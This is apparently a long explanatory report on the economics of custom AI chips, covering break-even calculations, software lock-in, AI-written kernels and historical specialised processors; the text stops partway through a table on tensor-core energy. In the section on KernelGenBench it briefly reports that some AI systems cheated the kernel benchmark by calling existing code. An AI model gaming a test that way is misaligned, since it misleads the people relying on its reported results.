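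Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2024 that the chip would sell for $30,000 to $40,000, though Tom's Hardware reported that he later clarified that prices would vary because Nvidia would not sell just the chip. At $35,000, the price is more than five times the production cost, a gross margin of 82%. Part of that margin pays for Nvidia's research, chip design and software. A company that designs its own chip avoids the margin but has to pay for similar work itself.

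Avoiding a supplier's profit margin can make even a slower chip worthwhile, which is impossible in Thompson and Spanuth's model. In their model, a specialised chip must at least match the starting speed of general-purpose chips, because it has to match their average speed as they improve. Amazon's Trainium2 has about two-thirds of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 and a similar amount of memory. But it costs Amazon about $4,000, according to an estimate that Epoch AI cites, while the H100 has sold for more than $20,000. At those prices, Trainium2 offers over three times the H100's peak speed per dollar.

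A chip with a low price per unit of peak speed can still be poor value, because peak speed is a poor guide to how much useful work a chip does and the chip's price is only part of what it costs to run. As Nvidia prepared to launch the B200's generation, SemiAnalysis estimated that the H100's gross margin exceeded 85%, yet still judged Nvidia's chips better value over their whole life than any big buyer's in-house chip except the TPU.

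### A second calculation, for AI chips

For a large AI company, a simpler calculation is more useful. The company needs a certain amount of computing now and can get it from GPUs or from its own chips. Let *q* be the number of GPUs that one custom chip replaces in real work. If the company deploys *N* custom chips, it avoids buying *q* × *N* GPUs. It breaks even when the money saved equals the design cost plus the cost of the custom chips:

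q × N × GPU price = design cost + N × custom unit cost

Solving for *N* gives:

N = design cost/(q × GPU price − custom unit cost)

The bottom of the fraction is the saving on each custom chip. If the design costs $1 billion, a GPU costs $35,000, each custom chip costs $12,000 and *q* is 0.8, then each custom chip replaces $28,000 worth of GPU and saves $16,000. The company therefore needs 62,500 chips to break even.

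The GPU price is the midpoint of Huang's range, and $12,000 is Epoch AI's median estimate of what Google pays for its seventh-generation TPU. The value of *q* and the design cost are illustrative. Chip designers rarely publish their design costs, and $1 billion is far above the older estimates of tens of millions. The $1 billion may also count some costs twice, because Google's partner Broadcom does the TPU's physical design and presumably recovers part of the cost of that work through the chip's price.

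The calculation is very sensitive to delay. If the custom chip arrives a year late and GPUs have meanwhile become 40% faster (also an illustrative figure) at the same price, *q* falls from 0.8 to 0.57, which halves the saving per chip and doubles the break-even volume.

| Case | Saving per custom chip | Break-even volume |
|---|---|---|
| On time, q = 0.8 | $16,000 | 62,500 |
| One year late, q = 0.57 | $8,000 | 125,000 |
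| Two years late, q = 0.41 | about $2,300 | about 437,500 |
| Three years late, q = 0.29 | none | never |

Once a custom chip has been delayed by about two and a half years, the GPU it would replace costs less than the custom chip, and no production volume can repay the design cost. In Thompson and Spanuth's model, by contrast, some production volume always repays the design cost if the speed-up is large enough. A company that designs its own AI chip therefore takes a considerable risk that a delay will prevent it from recovering that cost.

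Price uncertainty matters less. Epoch AI gives a range of $33,000 to $42,000 per GPU for the B200 in its most common configuration, and $9,800 to $14,700 for the TPU. Across these ranges, the break-even volume runs from about 42,000 to 85,000 on-time chips. Broadcom spends $4,600 to $5,500 making each TPU and earns a gross margin of about 60%, so Google avoids Nvidia's margin but pays a smaller one to Broadcom. At a unit cost of $5,000, the break-even volume would fall to about 43,000, though Google would then have to do Broadcom's share of the design.

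The two models can also give different answers for the same chip. With Thompson and Spanuth's inputs ($30 million for the design, $100 for the general-purpose chip and $50 for the specialised one), the second formula gives break-even volumes of about 3,000 for a 100-fold speed-up, 32,000 for a tenfold one and 200,000 for a twofold one. In Thompson and Spanuth's model, the user runs one general-purpose chip at a time, so the benefit of a very fast chip is spread over decades, during which general-purpose chips catch up. An AI company can benefit immediately, because each chip that is 100 times as fast saves it from buying 100 general-purpose chips.

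### The costs left out

The second formula includes only the costs of the design and the chips. Every chip also needs a place in a server, a network connection, electricity and cooling. These extra costs make a custom chip that is slower than a GPU less worthwhile, since a company needs 1.25 chips with a *q* of 0.8 to replace each GPU.

By Epoch AI's figures, a GPU in one of Nvidia's large server racks costs about $10,000 more than a GPU on its own, because the price includes the other server parts and the network inside the rack. If each custom chip needs the same $10,000 of equipment, its owner spends that amount but saves only $8,000 on equipment for GPUs. On this rough estimate, the saving per chip falls from $16,000 to $14,000, and the break-even volume rises to about 71,000 chips.

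Electricity use could make a custom chip either more or less likely to repay its design cost. A chip that does more work per watt than a GPU saves money for as long as it runs, while a less efficient one adds to the electricity bill. If a data centre's power supply is fixed, the chip's efficiency also limits how much computing the owner can install.

Software adds to the design cost, because the owner needs programmers to write and maintain tools for a chip that few others use. The chance of failure also adds to it, because if only half of a company's designs go into use, each successful design has to recover the cost of two, which doubles the break-even volume.

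### The much lower threshold for inference chips

Zhang, Huda and colleagues (2022), in *A Full-Stack Search Technique for Domain Optimized Deep Learning Accelerators*, reached a much lower figure. They wrote a program, FAST, that searches automatically for the best chip design for a given neural network. They calculated that one of its designs, an inference chip for a single network, could break even at 2,164 to 3,534 units.

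They compared the savings from a new chip with its design cost:

Return = old cost × (S − 1)/(design cost × S)

The old cost is what the company would pay to buy and run its existing chips over three years. *S* is the factor by which performance per dollar improves, so the new chips do the same work for the old cost divided by *S*. The company breaks even when the return equals one.

For the old chips, Zhang and colleagues used the $199,000 price of an Nvidia server with eight A100 GPUs, or about $25,000 per GPU. They added electricity and other shared costs. They estimated that a design takes 65 engineer-years, the average of the figures for a small research chip (12.5) and the chip in Tesla's cars (117). At $240,000 per engineer plus 65% in overheads, the labour costs about $26 million. Masks and licensed circuits bring the total design cost to a little over $40 million, judging by the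 break-even volumes.

That design cost explains most of the gap between their result and the 62,500 chips above. With a design cost of $44 million instead of $1 billion, the second formula gives 2,750 chips, well within Zhang and colleagues' range. The saving per chip is roughly the same in both calculations, so the difference is mainly over whether a competitive AI chip costs tens of millions of dollars to design or far more.

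Their formula also shows why volume matters more than speed. A new chip can't save more than the whole cost of the old ones. A 1.5-fold improvement saves a third of that cost and a 100-fold improvement saves 99%, so the much larger improvement only triples the saving. Zhang and colleagues point out that 8,000 chips with the smaller improvement bring a better return than 2,000 with the larger one. They therefore favour a design that serves several networks, since its owner would find uses for many more chips. Their version for five networks needed 2,792 chips to break even, hardly more than the single-network designs.

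Companies usually want a project to return several times its cost, rather than just break even. A return of eight times the cost would take between 17,000 and 28,000 chips. Microsoft's pilot with 1,632 reconfigurable chips in its Bing search engine would have been too small to break even, but the company later installed more than a million of them. Zhang and colleagues argue that their method understates the benefits. Faster answers can raise revenue, and a half-second delay reduced Bing's revenue per user by 1.2%. A better chip may also make it practical to run larger models.

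There are stronger reasons to think the threshold is too low for training chips. Zhang and colleagues only simulated their chips, and the designs lacked features needed for training across thousands of chips. They also measured performance gains against Google's third-generation TPU but took costs from an Nvidia server, because TPU costs are confidential. Epoch AI estimates that Google paid only about $3,400 for each fourth-generation TPU. A company that already has cheap custom chips therefore saves less by replacing them than one that pays Nvidia's prices, so it needs a higher volume to break even.

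Cheaper design would make narrower chips worthwhile. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (Green, Le Goues and Brown, 2026) gives an example from software, in which AI coding agents wrote separate programs for 189 families of logic problems at an average cost of $37 each. These programs were on average five times as fast as leading general ones, even counting the time to check the answers. Chip designers cannot expect costs to fall that far, because manufacturing a new chip remains extremely expensive. Zhang and colleagues estimate that engineers account for about three-fifths of the design cost, so even free engineering would leave two-fifths to pay.

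### What happens if Nvidia cuts its prices

All the savings in the second calculation depend on the price Nvidia sets for its GPUs. If Nvidia cut that price from $35,000 to $20,000, a custom chip delivered on time would save only $4,000, and its owner would need 250,000 of them to recover a $1 billion design cost. At $15,000 the saving would disappear. Nvidia would still earn a gross margin of 57% at that price, if the GPU costs $6,400 to make.

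Nvidia therefore has room to undercut custom chips, but general price cuts would be very expensive. By October 2025 it had shipped about three million GPUs of the B200's generation, according to Huang, so a cut of $15,000 on each would have cost it $45 billion in revenue. It would do better to offer discounts only to the few customers large enough to design their own chips. For such a customer, a credible custom design can be worth having even if it never reaches its break-even volume, because it helps the customer negotiate GPU prices. Once the customer has paid for the design, that money no longer affects its choice between the two chips, so with these figures it would keep ordering custom chips until the price of a GPU fell below $15,000.

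## How shared software keeps users on one kind of chip

A chip can be cheap enough to repay its design cost and still fail to attract users, because their programs already run well on other hardware. Adapting those programs takes time, and how much depends on the layer of software users wrote them in.

### From Python code to the chip

Developers usually write an AI model in Python with a framework, a library of ready-made operations for building and training neural networks. The most popular is PyTorch, which Facebook (now Meta) released in 2016. Google's engineers mostly use JAX, which Google developed. In either framework, the instruction to multiply two matrices is the same whichever chip runs it.

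The framework can run each operation as soon as the program reaches it, which developers call eager mode. Or it can pass the whole model to a compiler, which translates it into instructions for a particular chip. A compiler can merge several operations into one, so the chip does not have to write each intermediate result to memory and read it back. *TorchTPU* (Basile, Ko and colleagues, 2026) reports that even in eager mode, merging makes programs on Google's TPUs faster by 50% to 100% or more.

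The chip runs kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation or several merged together. A kernel determines how data move through the chip's memories and how its arithmetic units share the work. Compilers generate many kernels, but engineers still write the most important ones by hand. The driver, the lowest layer of the software, loads the kernels and starts them.

| Layer | Examples | Where the same code can run |
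|---|---|---|
| Framework | PyTorch, JAX | Most makers' AI chips |
| Compiler | XLA | CPUs, GPUs and TPUs |
| Shared kernel language | Triton | Several makers' chips, at varying speed |
| Maker's kernel language | CUDA (Nvidia), NKI (Amazon's Trainium) | One maker's chips |
| Library of tuned kernels | cuBLAS (Nvidia) | One maker's chips |
| Driver | Each maker has its own | One maker's chips |

Very few AI developers write the code that a chip executes, as Business Standard's *Google works to erode Nvidia's software advantage with Meta's help* explains. But the speed of their programs depends on that code. Nvidia's engineers have spent years making PyTorch fast on Nvidia's chips, while Google tuned its TPU software around JAX. A PyTorch user who moved to TPUs could therefore keep most of their Python code but lose the benefit of Nvidia's tuning.

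Sometimes the model itself has to change. Basile and colleagues often see models whose attention heads (parallel units that relate the words of a text to one another) are 64 numbers wide. Current TPUs multiply matrices most efficiently at widths of 128 or 256. Such a model can run on a TPU, but its developers would have to change its design and probably retrain it to reach full speed.

### How CUDA widened the GPU's use

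Nearly every computer already had a GPU for its display when scientists began wanting to use it for other work. Thompson and Spanuth report that because GPUs were hard to program, only the most skilled programmers who most wanted speed used them for anything but graphics. They had to write a physics calculation as if they were drawing a picture. Nvidia's CUDA let them write it in an extended version of C instead, as a function that the GPU runs many times in parallel. Programmers then brought applications from manufacturing, finance and weather modelling to the GPU.

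Neural networks benefited greatly from GPUs. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) describes a 2012 Google experiment that used 16,000 CPU cores to recognise cats in images. A year later, other researchers did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

Some of the GPU's reported lead came from the software, not the chip. Nvidia has claimed speed-ups over CPUs of five times in plasma physics, 18 times in simulating seismic waves and more than 35 times for an image-recognition network. Researchers at Intel, which sells CPUs, had earlier objected that such comparisons used poorly optimised CPU programs. After optimising the software, they found that the GPU was only 2.5 times as fast. Thompson and Spanuth reply that programmers rarely optimise that much, so the larger figures may be closer to what a typical user gained.

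Two specialised chips of the same period did much worse. IBM, Sony and Toshiba developed the Cell processor, which had its first major use in the PlayStation 3 games console in 2006. The line ended three years later, which Thompson and Spanuth attribute partly to how hard the chip was to program. They also report that ClearSpeed Technology, which built highly parallel chips, had to shrink after three years because of low sales.

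The evidence on ClearSpeed is weak. Thompson and Spanuth cite a 2008 news report headlined "ClearSpeed cuts costs despite sales boost", so sales were apparently rising, though they may still have been too low to cover the company's costs. They also don't show that the difficulty of programming caused the low sales. Cell supports their argument better, but even there they call programming only one of the causes.

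A more convincing difference is that gamers kept paying for new GPUs while programmers slowly learned to use them for other things. Hooker writes that the neural-network chips of the 1980s and 1990s had neither a consumer market to support them nor shared software.

### What it costs to switch

Thompson and Spanuth estimate that rewriting a program for a different kind of chip costs $11 per line. They assume that a programmer earns $75,000 a year, costs the employer another 30% in taxes and benefits, works 1,780 hours a year and writes five lines an hour. At that rate, rewriting a 100,000-line program would cost about $1.1 million, and rewriting one the size of Microsoft Office, which has about 45 million lines, would cost about $500 million. The true cost is probably higher, because five lines an hour is fast for complex code and few programmers know the low-level languages that specialised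 chips often need.

This cost discourages movement in both directions. Suppose the owner of the 100,000-line program is considering a specialised chip. Moving makes sense only if it saves more than $1.1 million. If general-purpose chips later become the cheaper choice, moving back may cost another $1.1 million, so the owner stays put until they are cheaper by more than that amount. In between, the owner keeps whichever chip the program already runs on. (Moving back costs less if someone has maintained the old version of the code.)

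Thompson and Spanuth expected that users who left CPUs for specialised chips would be slow to return, even if CPUs started improving quickly again. In AI, the same difficulty of switching now mostly keeps users on GPUs, because most AI code already runs on them. Users also have less reason to leave because the matrix units Nvidia added to its GPUs let one product serve both scientific simulation and deep learning, as The Next Platform's *The Era of General Purpose Computers is Ending* notes.

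Rewriting a program costs about the same however many chips will run it, so the expense matters much less to large users. If each custom chip saves $16,000, as in the earlier break-even example, a $1.1 million rewrite pays for itself after about 70 chips. The expense is negligible for a company with hundreds of thousands of chips, but a university laboratory with eight would save only $128,000. A big AI developer probably loses more from the delay, since its engineers could have spent those months improving the model.

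### The hardware lottery

Software and chips also influence which ideas researchers pursue. Hooker's term "hardware lottery" describes cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

Hooker's main example is the neural network. Researchers invented backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how to adjust a network's parameters, in 1963 and reinvented it in 1976 and 1988. By 1989 they had combined it with convolutional networks, but the field took about three more decades to accept deep networks as promising. She blames this largely on CPUs, which handled matrix multiplication badly because data had to pass through a narrow channel between processor and memory. Meanwhile, the dominant AI languages, LISP and Prolog, suited programs built from logical rules, which is what most researchers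 worked on.

The lottery can reinforce itself. Hooker cites an estimate that a chip is worth developing only if its use will last more than three years. Chip designers therefore design for calculations that companies already depend on, and matrix multiplication is the safest choice. Researchers then get the best results from models that consist mostly of matrix multiplication, such as the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. Their success gives designers a reason to devote more of the next chip to matrices. This feedback makes specialised chips a safer investment by reducing the risk that AI will move to a calculation they cannot do.

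Designs that depend on operations the shared software does not support well can run poorly. Capsule networks, for example, are an image-recognition design meant to handle rotated objects better. Hooker reports that their unusual operations ran reasonably well on CPUs but very poorly on GPUs and TPUs. GPUs are more flexible than TPUs, but that did not help because nobody had written fast kernels for these operations.

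*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the argument to transformers and warns that chips optimised for them may lead researchers to neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage over several steps. The example is imperfect, because text diffusion models usually rely on large matrix multiplications too. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can also influence hardware, because developing algorithms for chips that are not yet common helps create a market for those chips.

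Hooker acknowledges that the theory is hard to test, since nobody can observe how an idea would have done on different hardware. Capsule networks may have failed because they were slow, or because they were not good enough to justify the effort of making them fast. Her historical evidence is stronger, because neural networks did succeed once suitable hardware arrived.

### A test of portability in 2023

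Mince, Dinh and colleagues (2023), in *The Grand Illusion*, measured how well code moved between chips. They tested three frameworks, PyTorch, JAX and Google's older TensorFlow, on an Nvidia T4 GPU and a third-generation TPU. They ranked each framework's functions by their use in about 22 million Python files, then took the top 20 and five random ones from each decile. After removing duplicates and functions they couldn't test, they had 63 to 65 per framework. They adapted the framework's own tests for each function and ran them three times on each chip.

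| Framework | Functions that failed partly or completely on the GPU | On the TPU |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% |
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% |
| JAX | 2% | 3% |

Popular functions did no better, as 46% of the 20 most-used PyTorch functions failed on the TPU. Of the 43 PyTorch functions that Mince and colleagues could time on both chips, 35 took more than ten times as long on the TPU. The worst was a sorting function, which took 948 milliseconds on the TPU instead of 0.16. But with JAX, 56 of 61 functions ran faster on the TPU.

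The JAX result is the most informative, because it shows that the chip could do this kind of work and that PyTorch's poor results came mainly from the software. But the test overstates what a typical user would have lost. A TPU works best when a compiler can optimise a whole model, whereas Mince and colleagues timed isolated functions, some so short that preparing and starting them probably took most of the measured time. They chose single functions so that the results would also apply to unusual research code.

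In 2020, Google and Facebook said that most standard PyTorch programs would run on TPUs "with minimal modifications", according to VentureBeat's *Google’s Cloud TPUs now better support PyTorch*. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, promised "minimal code changes" for the first Trainium in 2022. Google and Facebook's software passed operations that TPUs didn't support to a CPU. Mince and colleagues forced each test to run on a single device, so some operations that failed in their tests might have run in practice, only more slowly.

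### Signs that the barrier is falling

Google and Amazon repeated that promise in 2026 and backed it with more thorough engineering. Google's earlier PyTorch software required every chip in a group to run exactly the same code. Real programs often break that rule, for example by having one process do extra work to keep a log. Developers had to remove such differences by hand. Basile and colleagues designed TorchTPU, which replaces the earlier software, to accept these differences. They also connected it through an interface that PyTorch provides for new hardware, so a developer can in principle switch to a TPU by changing one setting.

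Google released TorchTPU as open source in October 2026. Help Net Security's *Google open-sourced TorchTPU, so PyTorch on TPUs just got a lot easier* (2026) reports that Meta already uses it in production for language models, advertising and recommendations. In Google's own test, training an 8-billion-parameter model reached up to 52% of the chips' peak speed, and throughput grew almost in proportion to the number of chips, up to 8,192. That is a respectable result, but Google gave no figure for the same job on GPUs, and the model is small by current standards. TPU support for a widely used reinforcement-learning framework is still in preview.

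Amazon announced a similar tool for Trainium, TorchNeuron, on 19 October, according to Mint's *Can Amazon’s new TorchNeuron tool challenge Nvidia’s dominance in AI chips?* (2026). Amazon ran the same training script on a conventional chip and on Trainium, changing only the setting that selects the chip, and says the model learned the same things at the same rate. This is good evidence that the code works correctly, but it does not show how fast the code runs. Amazon has published no performance figures against rival chips, according to Clubic's *Avec TorchNeuron, Amazon ouvre une brèche dans la forteresse logicielle de NVIDIA*.

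The largest developers did not wait for these tools. Amazon's *Trainium3 UltraServers now available* lists Anthropic among the customers that use Trainium to reduce training and inference costs, and SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic has also ordered at least a million TPUs. In *Running PyTorch natively on Google TPUs*, a presentation by Meta and Google staff, van Greunen, Basile and Ko (2026) say that "mixed fleets are the new standard." Both companies want to depend less on Nvidia, so they have an interest in saying this. Still, Anthropic's purchases show that a company with enough engineers can work with several kinds of chip at once, though they are little evidence of whether smaller companies can.

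Getting full performance from Trainium is still difficult. Cartesia, a voice AI company that tried TorchNeuron early, could run its model on Trainium with few changes. But its engineers still write kernels by hand for the layers that most affect response time, its co-founder Arjun Desai told ITPro (*Amazon targets Trainium gains with new TorchNeuron developer tool*). They use NKI, a language Amazon developed specifically for Trainium, as ServerNews' *Amazon представила TorchNeuron* explains. Code written in NKI would need rewriting for any other maker's chip, so the more a company tunes its model for Trainium, the harder it is to switch.

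New models also tend to run on Nvidia's chips first. Many companies run openly available models with vLLM or SGLang, two programs that serve a model to its users. In September 2026, SemiAnalysis found that the developers of both focused on supporting new models on Nvidia's chips from the day of release. Support for AMD's GPUs was passable, while TPUs did not yet have release-day support. Google announced TPU support in both programs in October, but until new models prove to run on TPUs just as soon, a company that wants each one immediately has a reason to prefer GPUs.

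### Kernels written by AI

If AI systems could write fast kernels for any chip, Nvidia's years of tuning would give it much less of an advantage, but early results were poor. The leading models of early 2025 matched PyTorch's speed on fewer than 20% of the 250 tasks in KernelBench, a test of kernel writing for Nvidia GPUs, according to a summary in *AutoSci* (2026). Some of the published successes are also doubtful, because *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) found that the benchmark's checks for correct results were too weak. With stricter checks, models rarely beat PyTorch on operations limited by arithmetic speed, but did better on operations limited by memory, where merging several steps saves time.

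Models have since become much better at writing kernels that work. In *KernelGenBench*, Zang, Tao and colleagues (2026) had AI systems write 110 PyTorch operations in Triton for six hardware platforms: Nvidia, the Chinese makers Moore Threads, Hygon and Iluvatar CoreX, and two unnamed platforms. A kernel counted as correct only if it passed every test, and further checks caught systems that cheated by calling existing code.

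The coding agent Claude Code, running the model Opus 4.6, produced correct kernels for 92% of the operations on Nvidia and for 83% to 96% on the other platforms. Other systems did less well when moved from Nvidia to other platforms. For example, AutoKernel, an agent built to write kernels, fell from 87% on Nvidia to 25% on Iluvatar CoreX when running the model GLM-5.0.

Claude Code's working kernels averaged 86% of the speed of PyTorch's existing ones on Nvidia, but only 18% on one of the anonymous platforms. Writing kernels for the other platforms also took 1.3 to 2.1 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) and 1.7 to 2 times as many hours as for Nvidia.

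In a separate test on Nvidia's A100 GPU, the AI systems had to match cuBLAS, Nvidia's library of tuned kernels for matrix arithmetic. The typical system's working kernels ran at about half the library's speed. Chipmakers supply such kernels for their own chips, so users rarely need to write them, but if they did, the slowdown would be serious because training consists mostly of matrix multiplication. Users are more likely to need kernels for the specialised operations in programs such as vLLM. The typical system succeeded on only 26% of those tasks, though its working kernels were about 24% faster than the existing ones.

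These attempts cost very little compared with human programming. Zang and colleagues spent about $20,000 on 15 billion tokens, or $1.33 per million. The specialised agents used about five million tokens per successful operation, or about $7 at that average price, which is less than Thompson and Spanuth's estimate for a single line of code. The $7 figure is rough because the models differ widely in price and an engineer still has to check the result.

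Most of the results also come from a single run with a limit of 30 minutes per operation, and the platforms Zang and colleagues name do not include TPUs or Trainium. Newer models have already replaced Opus 4.6, so the speed gap may now be smaller. If the gap closes, companies will find it much easier to leave Nvidia, but those that stay can use the same agents to make their Nvidia kernels faster.

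## Dedicated chips that general-purpose processors overtook or absorbed

General-purpose processors have replaced many specialised chips that once outperformed them. They overtook some and absorbed the functions of others, whose dedicated circuits are now part of the general-purpose processor.

### Overtaken by faster processors

The Cray-1 supercomputer of 1976 was a vector machine, in which one instruction could apply an operation to up to 64 pairs of numbers. It could do up to 160 million floating-point operations per second, hundreds of times as many as an ordinary minicomputer. Weapons laboratories and weather centres paid millions of dollars for one. Thompson and Spanuth attribute the decline of such hardware to the rapid improvement of general-purpose processors. Engineers also learned to link thousands of cheap processors. Cray's company lost its independence in 1996, and in 1997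 a machine built from Intel's Pentium Pro, a processor for PCs and servers, topped the list of the world's fastest supercomputers.

Vector machines kept a niche, and one from Japan's NEC led the Top500 list of supercomputers from 2002 to 2004. After overtaking Cray's machines, CPU makers absorbed part of his idea by adding vector instructions to their own chips. Specialised processors later returned to supercomputing as GPUs and similar chips. Thompson and Spanuth report that only a handful of the top 500 supercomputers used them until 2010, but that in 2018 they added more performance to the list than general-purpose processors did.

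In the 1970s, MIT researchers developed the Lisp machine, a computer built to run Lisp, then a leading language of AI research. Lisp programs usually don't declare in advance whether a value is a number or a list, so the computer has to check before operating on it, which takes extra instructions on an ordinary processor. The Lisp machine attached a few tag bits to each value to mark its type, and checked them while doing the arithmetic. Symbolics, an MIT spin-off, introduced its best-known model in 1983. By the end of the decade, better compilers let ordinary workstations run Lisp well for much less money. At about the same time, the market collapsed for expert systems, the rule-based AI programs that many customers wanted the machines for. Symbolics filed for bankruptcy in 1993.

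A chip can also fall behind before it goes on sale. In the mid-1980s, the Scottish hi-fi maker Linn Products designed a processor called Rekursiv, which worked directly on the objects in a program instead of on bytes. By the time Linn had a working version, new general-purpose processors such as Sun's SPARC were faster, and the company abandoned the project in 1988.

The neural-network chips of the 1990s are the closest precedent for the TPU. Intel's ETANN, from 1989, stored 10,240 parameters as electric charges and used analogue circuits to do about two billion multiplications per second. A PC processor of that year did perhaps one or two million. From the early 1990s, the Oregon company Adaptive Solutions sold CNAPS, a digital chip with 64 simple processors working in step. It did about 1.6 billion multiplications per second and could also train a network.

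Neither chip outlasted the decade, but steady CPU improvement can't be the whole reason. Thompson and Spanuth put that improvement at 48% a year in the early 2000s, and at that rate CPUs would need more than 17 years to close a thousandfold gap.

One problem was that the chips had few customers. In 2016, *Arch2030* (Ceze, Hill and Wenisch, 2016), a report on the future of computer design, still held that specialised designs had succeeded commercially only in enormous markets, such as video games and video playback on phones. Another problem was that the chips sped up only part of a program. If a neural network's arithmetic takes 80% of a program's running time, even a chip that did it instantly would make the program only five times as fast.

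Intel also absorbed some of the function in 1997, when it added instructions to its Pentium processor that multiplied four pairs of 16-bit numbers at once. At 200 million steps per second, the processor could do at most 800 million multiplications per second. This was half the peak rate of a CNAPS chip, but people were buying the Pentium for their PCs anyway.

Today's custom AI chips do not share the first two problems, because their market is enormous and most of the work is matrix arithmetic. But they compete with general-purpose hardware that has absorbed their main function.

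### Absorbed into the general-purpose chip

Floating-point coprocessors are the clearest case of absorption. Intel's 8086 processor of 1978 had no floating-point circuits, so programs needed many integer instructions for each floating-point calculation. In 1980 Intel introduced the 8087, a separate chip that did these calculations directly and could be tens of times faster. Owners plugged it into a socket beside the CPU.

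Intel made the 8086 processor and the 8087 floating-point coprocessor as separate chips because one chip could not easily hold both. The 8086 had about 29,000 transistors and the 8087 about 45,000. By 1989, Intel's 486 had 1.2 million, of which an entire 8087 would have taken up less than 4%, and Intel put the floating-point unit on the same chip. The 486 ran the same floating-point instructions as the coprocessor, so existing programs still worked. (Intel also sold a cheaper 486 without a working floating-point unit for a few years.) Rival makers of coprocessors lost their market, but nearly every PC processor since has included dedicated floating-point circuits.

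PhysX lasted only two years as a separate chip. In 2006 a start-up called Ageia began selling it on a card that calculated how objects in a computer game fall, collide and break. Ageia promised that the card could handle far more moving objects than a CPU, but few games used it, and the graphics card still had to draw the extra objects. Nvidia bought Ageia in February 2008 and within months released a version of the PhysX software for its GPUs.

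Those GPUs were already parallel and programmable enough to do the physics work in software through CUDA, so Nvidia added no physics circuits to them. The GPU had technically overtaken the physics chip, and Nvidia absorbed Ageia's software and its place in the market.

Building a special function into a general-purpose chip makes sense when transistors are cheap and many of the chip's buyers will use the function, because every buyer pays for the added circuits. Phone makers have taken this furthest. Thompson and Spanuth report that by 2018, general-purpose processors covered less than 20% of an iPhone's main chip, while graphics, motion sensing, neural networks and other special functions took up the rest of the processing space.

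### Two theories of a recurring cycle

Engineers had noticed such reversals by 1968, when Myer and Sutherland described in *On the Design of Display Processors* a trap they had fallen into while designing graphics hardware. In early systems, the computer had to keep plotting every point on the screen, and the picture vanished whenever the computer did other work. Designers therefore added a small processor that repeatedly plotted a list of points from memory. Then they let it jump to another list, so that one description of the letter A could serve for every A on the screen. They gave it arithmetic to calculate lines, and then conditional instructions.

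By this point the display processor was a complete computer, too busy with complicated programs to keep plotting points. The obvious remedy was to add a small processor to do the plotting, which would restart the cycle that Myer and Sutherland called the wheel of reincarnation.

The phrase "wheel of reincarnation" later took on a slightly different meaning. In the original version, a specialised chip will become general-purpose and acquire a specialised helper of its own. In The Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, the cycle ends when someone decides that having two unlike processors is inefficient and folds the function back into the CPU. The Jargon File counts several turns of the wheel in graphics and one or two each in communications and floating-point processors, but neither version gives the length of a turn.

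GPUs fit the original version of the wheel of reincarnation better. They became programmable enough for physics and neural networks, and then acquired matrix units. CPUs have not absorbed them in data centres, though many laptops and phones have both on one chip. In the mailing-list discussion *Origins of the frame buffer device*, Pike (2023) complained that the wheel's bearings seemed to have "rusted solid" about a decade earlier. Another participant disagreed, because he saw the wheel turning in every decade of the GPU's history. The theory is loose enough to support both readings, so it is a poor forecast, though it describes a temptation in design well.

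A more precise theory, with a fixed period, comes from Tsugio Makimoto, an engineer who worked at Hitachi. He noticed in 1987 that the chip industry seemed to swing between standard and custom products every ten years. Makimoto (2013), in *Implications of Makimoto’s Wave*, divides the history as follows:

| Decade | Direction | Typical products |
|---|---|---|
| 1957–67 | Standard | Interchangeable transistors |
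| 1967–77 | Custom | Chips for calculators and watches |
| 1977–87 | Standard | Microprocessors |
| 1987–97 | Custom | Application-specific chips |
| 1997–2007 | Standard | Chips that users could program after purchase |
| 2007–17 | Custom | Apple's processors for phones and tablets |
| 2017–27 (forecast) | Standard | Highly flexible chips combining several kinds of unit |

He explains the swings by what customers want. They favour custom chips when they want high performance, low power, a low unit cost or a product unlike their rivals', and standard chips when they want a low initial cost, quick delivery or flexibility. When the industry moves far in one direction, the neglected demands pull it back. New design tools can push it towards custom chips, and a new kind of processor can push it towards standard ones. The trade-off between the two is essentially the one behind the break-even volume.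 The explanation is convincing, but it doesn't imply that a swing must take ten years.

Makimoto based his forecast for 2017–27 on the growing number of transistors on a chip, which he thought would make custom design too expensive for many applications. He has been half right so far. Nvidia's GPU, the best-selling AI chip, is the flexible combination of units he predicted. But Google and Amazon have invested heavily in custom AI chips since 2017, and Semiconductor Engineering's *The Other Side Of Makimoto’s Wave* describes a "huge resurgence" of custom hardware. Both kinds of chip are growing at once, which doesn't fit his theory that they alternate by decade.

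The chips described above are another test of the wave. If it applied to individual products, specialised chips should appear in decades when the industry favours custom designs and disappear in decades when it favours standard ones.

| Chip | Arrived | Superseded | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cray's vector machines | 1976 (custom) | 1997 (start of a standard decade) | 21 |
| 8087 coprocessor | 1980 (standard) | 1989 (custom) | 9 |
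| Symbolics' Lisp machine | 1983 (standard) | 1993 (custom) | 10 |
| ETANN and CNAPS | 1989 (custom) | about 1997 (start of a standard decade) | about 8 |
| PhysX | 2006 (standard) | 2008 (custom) | 2 |

Two of the five fit Makimoto's wave, and the other three did the reverse. The end dates are approximate, since a product line rarely stops in a single year. Makimoto was describing the direction of a whole industry, so this doesn't refute him, but a buyer could not have used his wave to predict when a particular chip would disappear. The lifespans also show no regular cycle, ranging from two years to about 21. They depended more on how soon a general-purpose chip could do the job and whether enough customers wanted it done.

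### Tensor cores

Since 2017, Nvidia has built matrix units called tensor cores into its GPUs. In the first version, one instruction multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices of 16-bit numbers and adds a third matrix to the product. Each of the 16 results takes four multiplications and four additions, so the instruction performs 128 operations. Tensor cores gave the V100, the first GPU to have them, a peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second, compared with 15.7 trillion for its ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

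A processor spends energy fetching and decoding each instruction and collecting the numbers it needs. A large instruction saves energy by spreading this overhead over many operations. *The Future of Computing* (Dally, 2019), a lecture by Nvidia's chief scientist, puts the overhead at 30 picojoules per instruction and compares four instructions. The last column is calculated from the lecture's figures.

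| Instruction | Operations | Energy for arithmetic, picojoules | Overhead as a share of the total | Total energy per operation, picojoules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit multiply-add | 2 | 1.5 | 95% | 15.8 |
| Four multiply-adds together | 8 | 6 | 83% | 4.5 |
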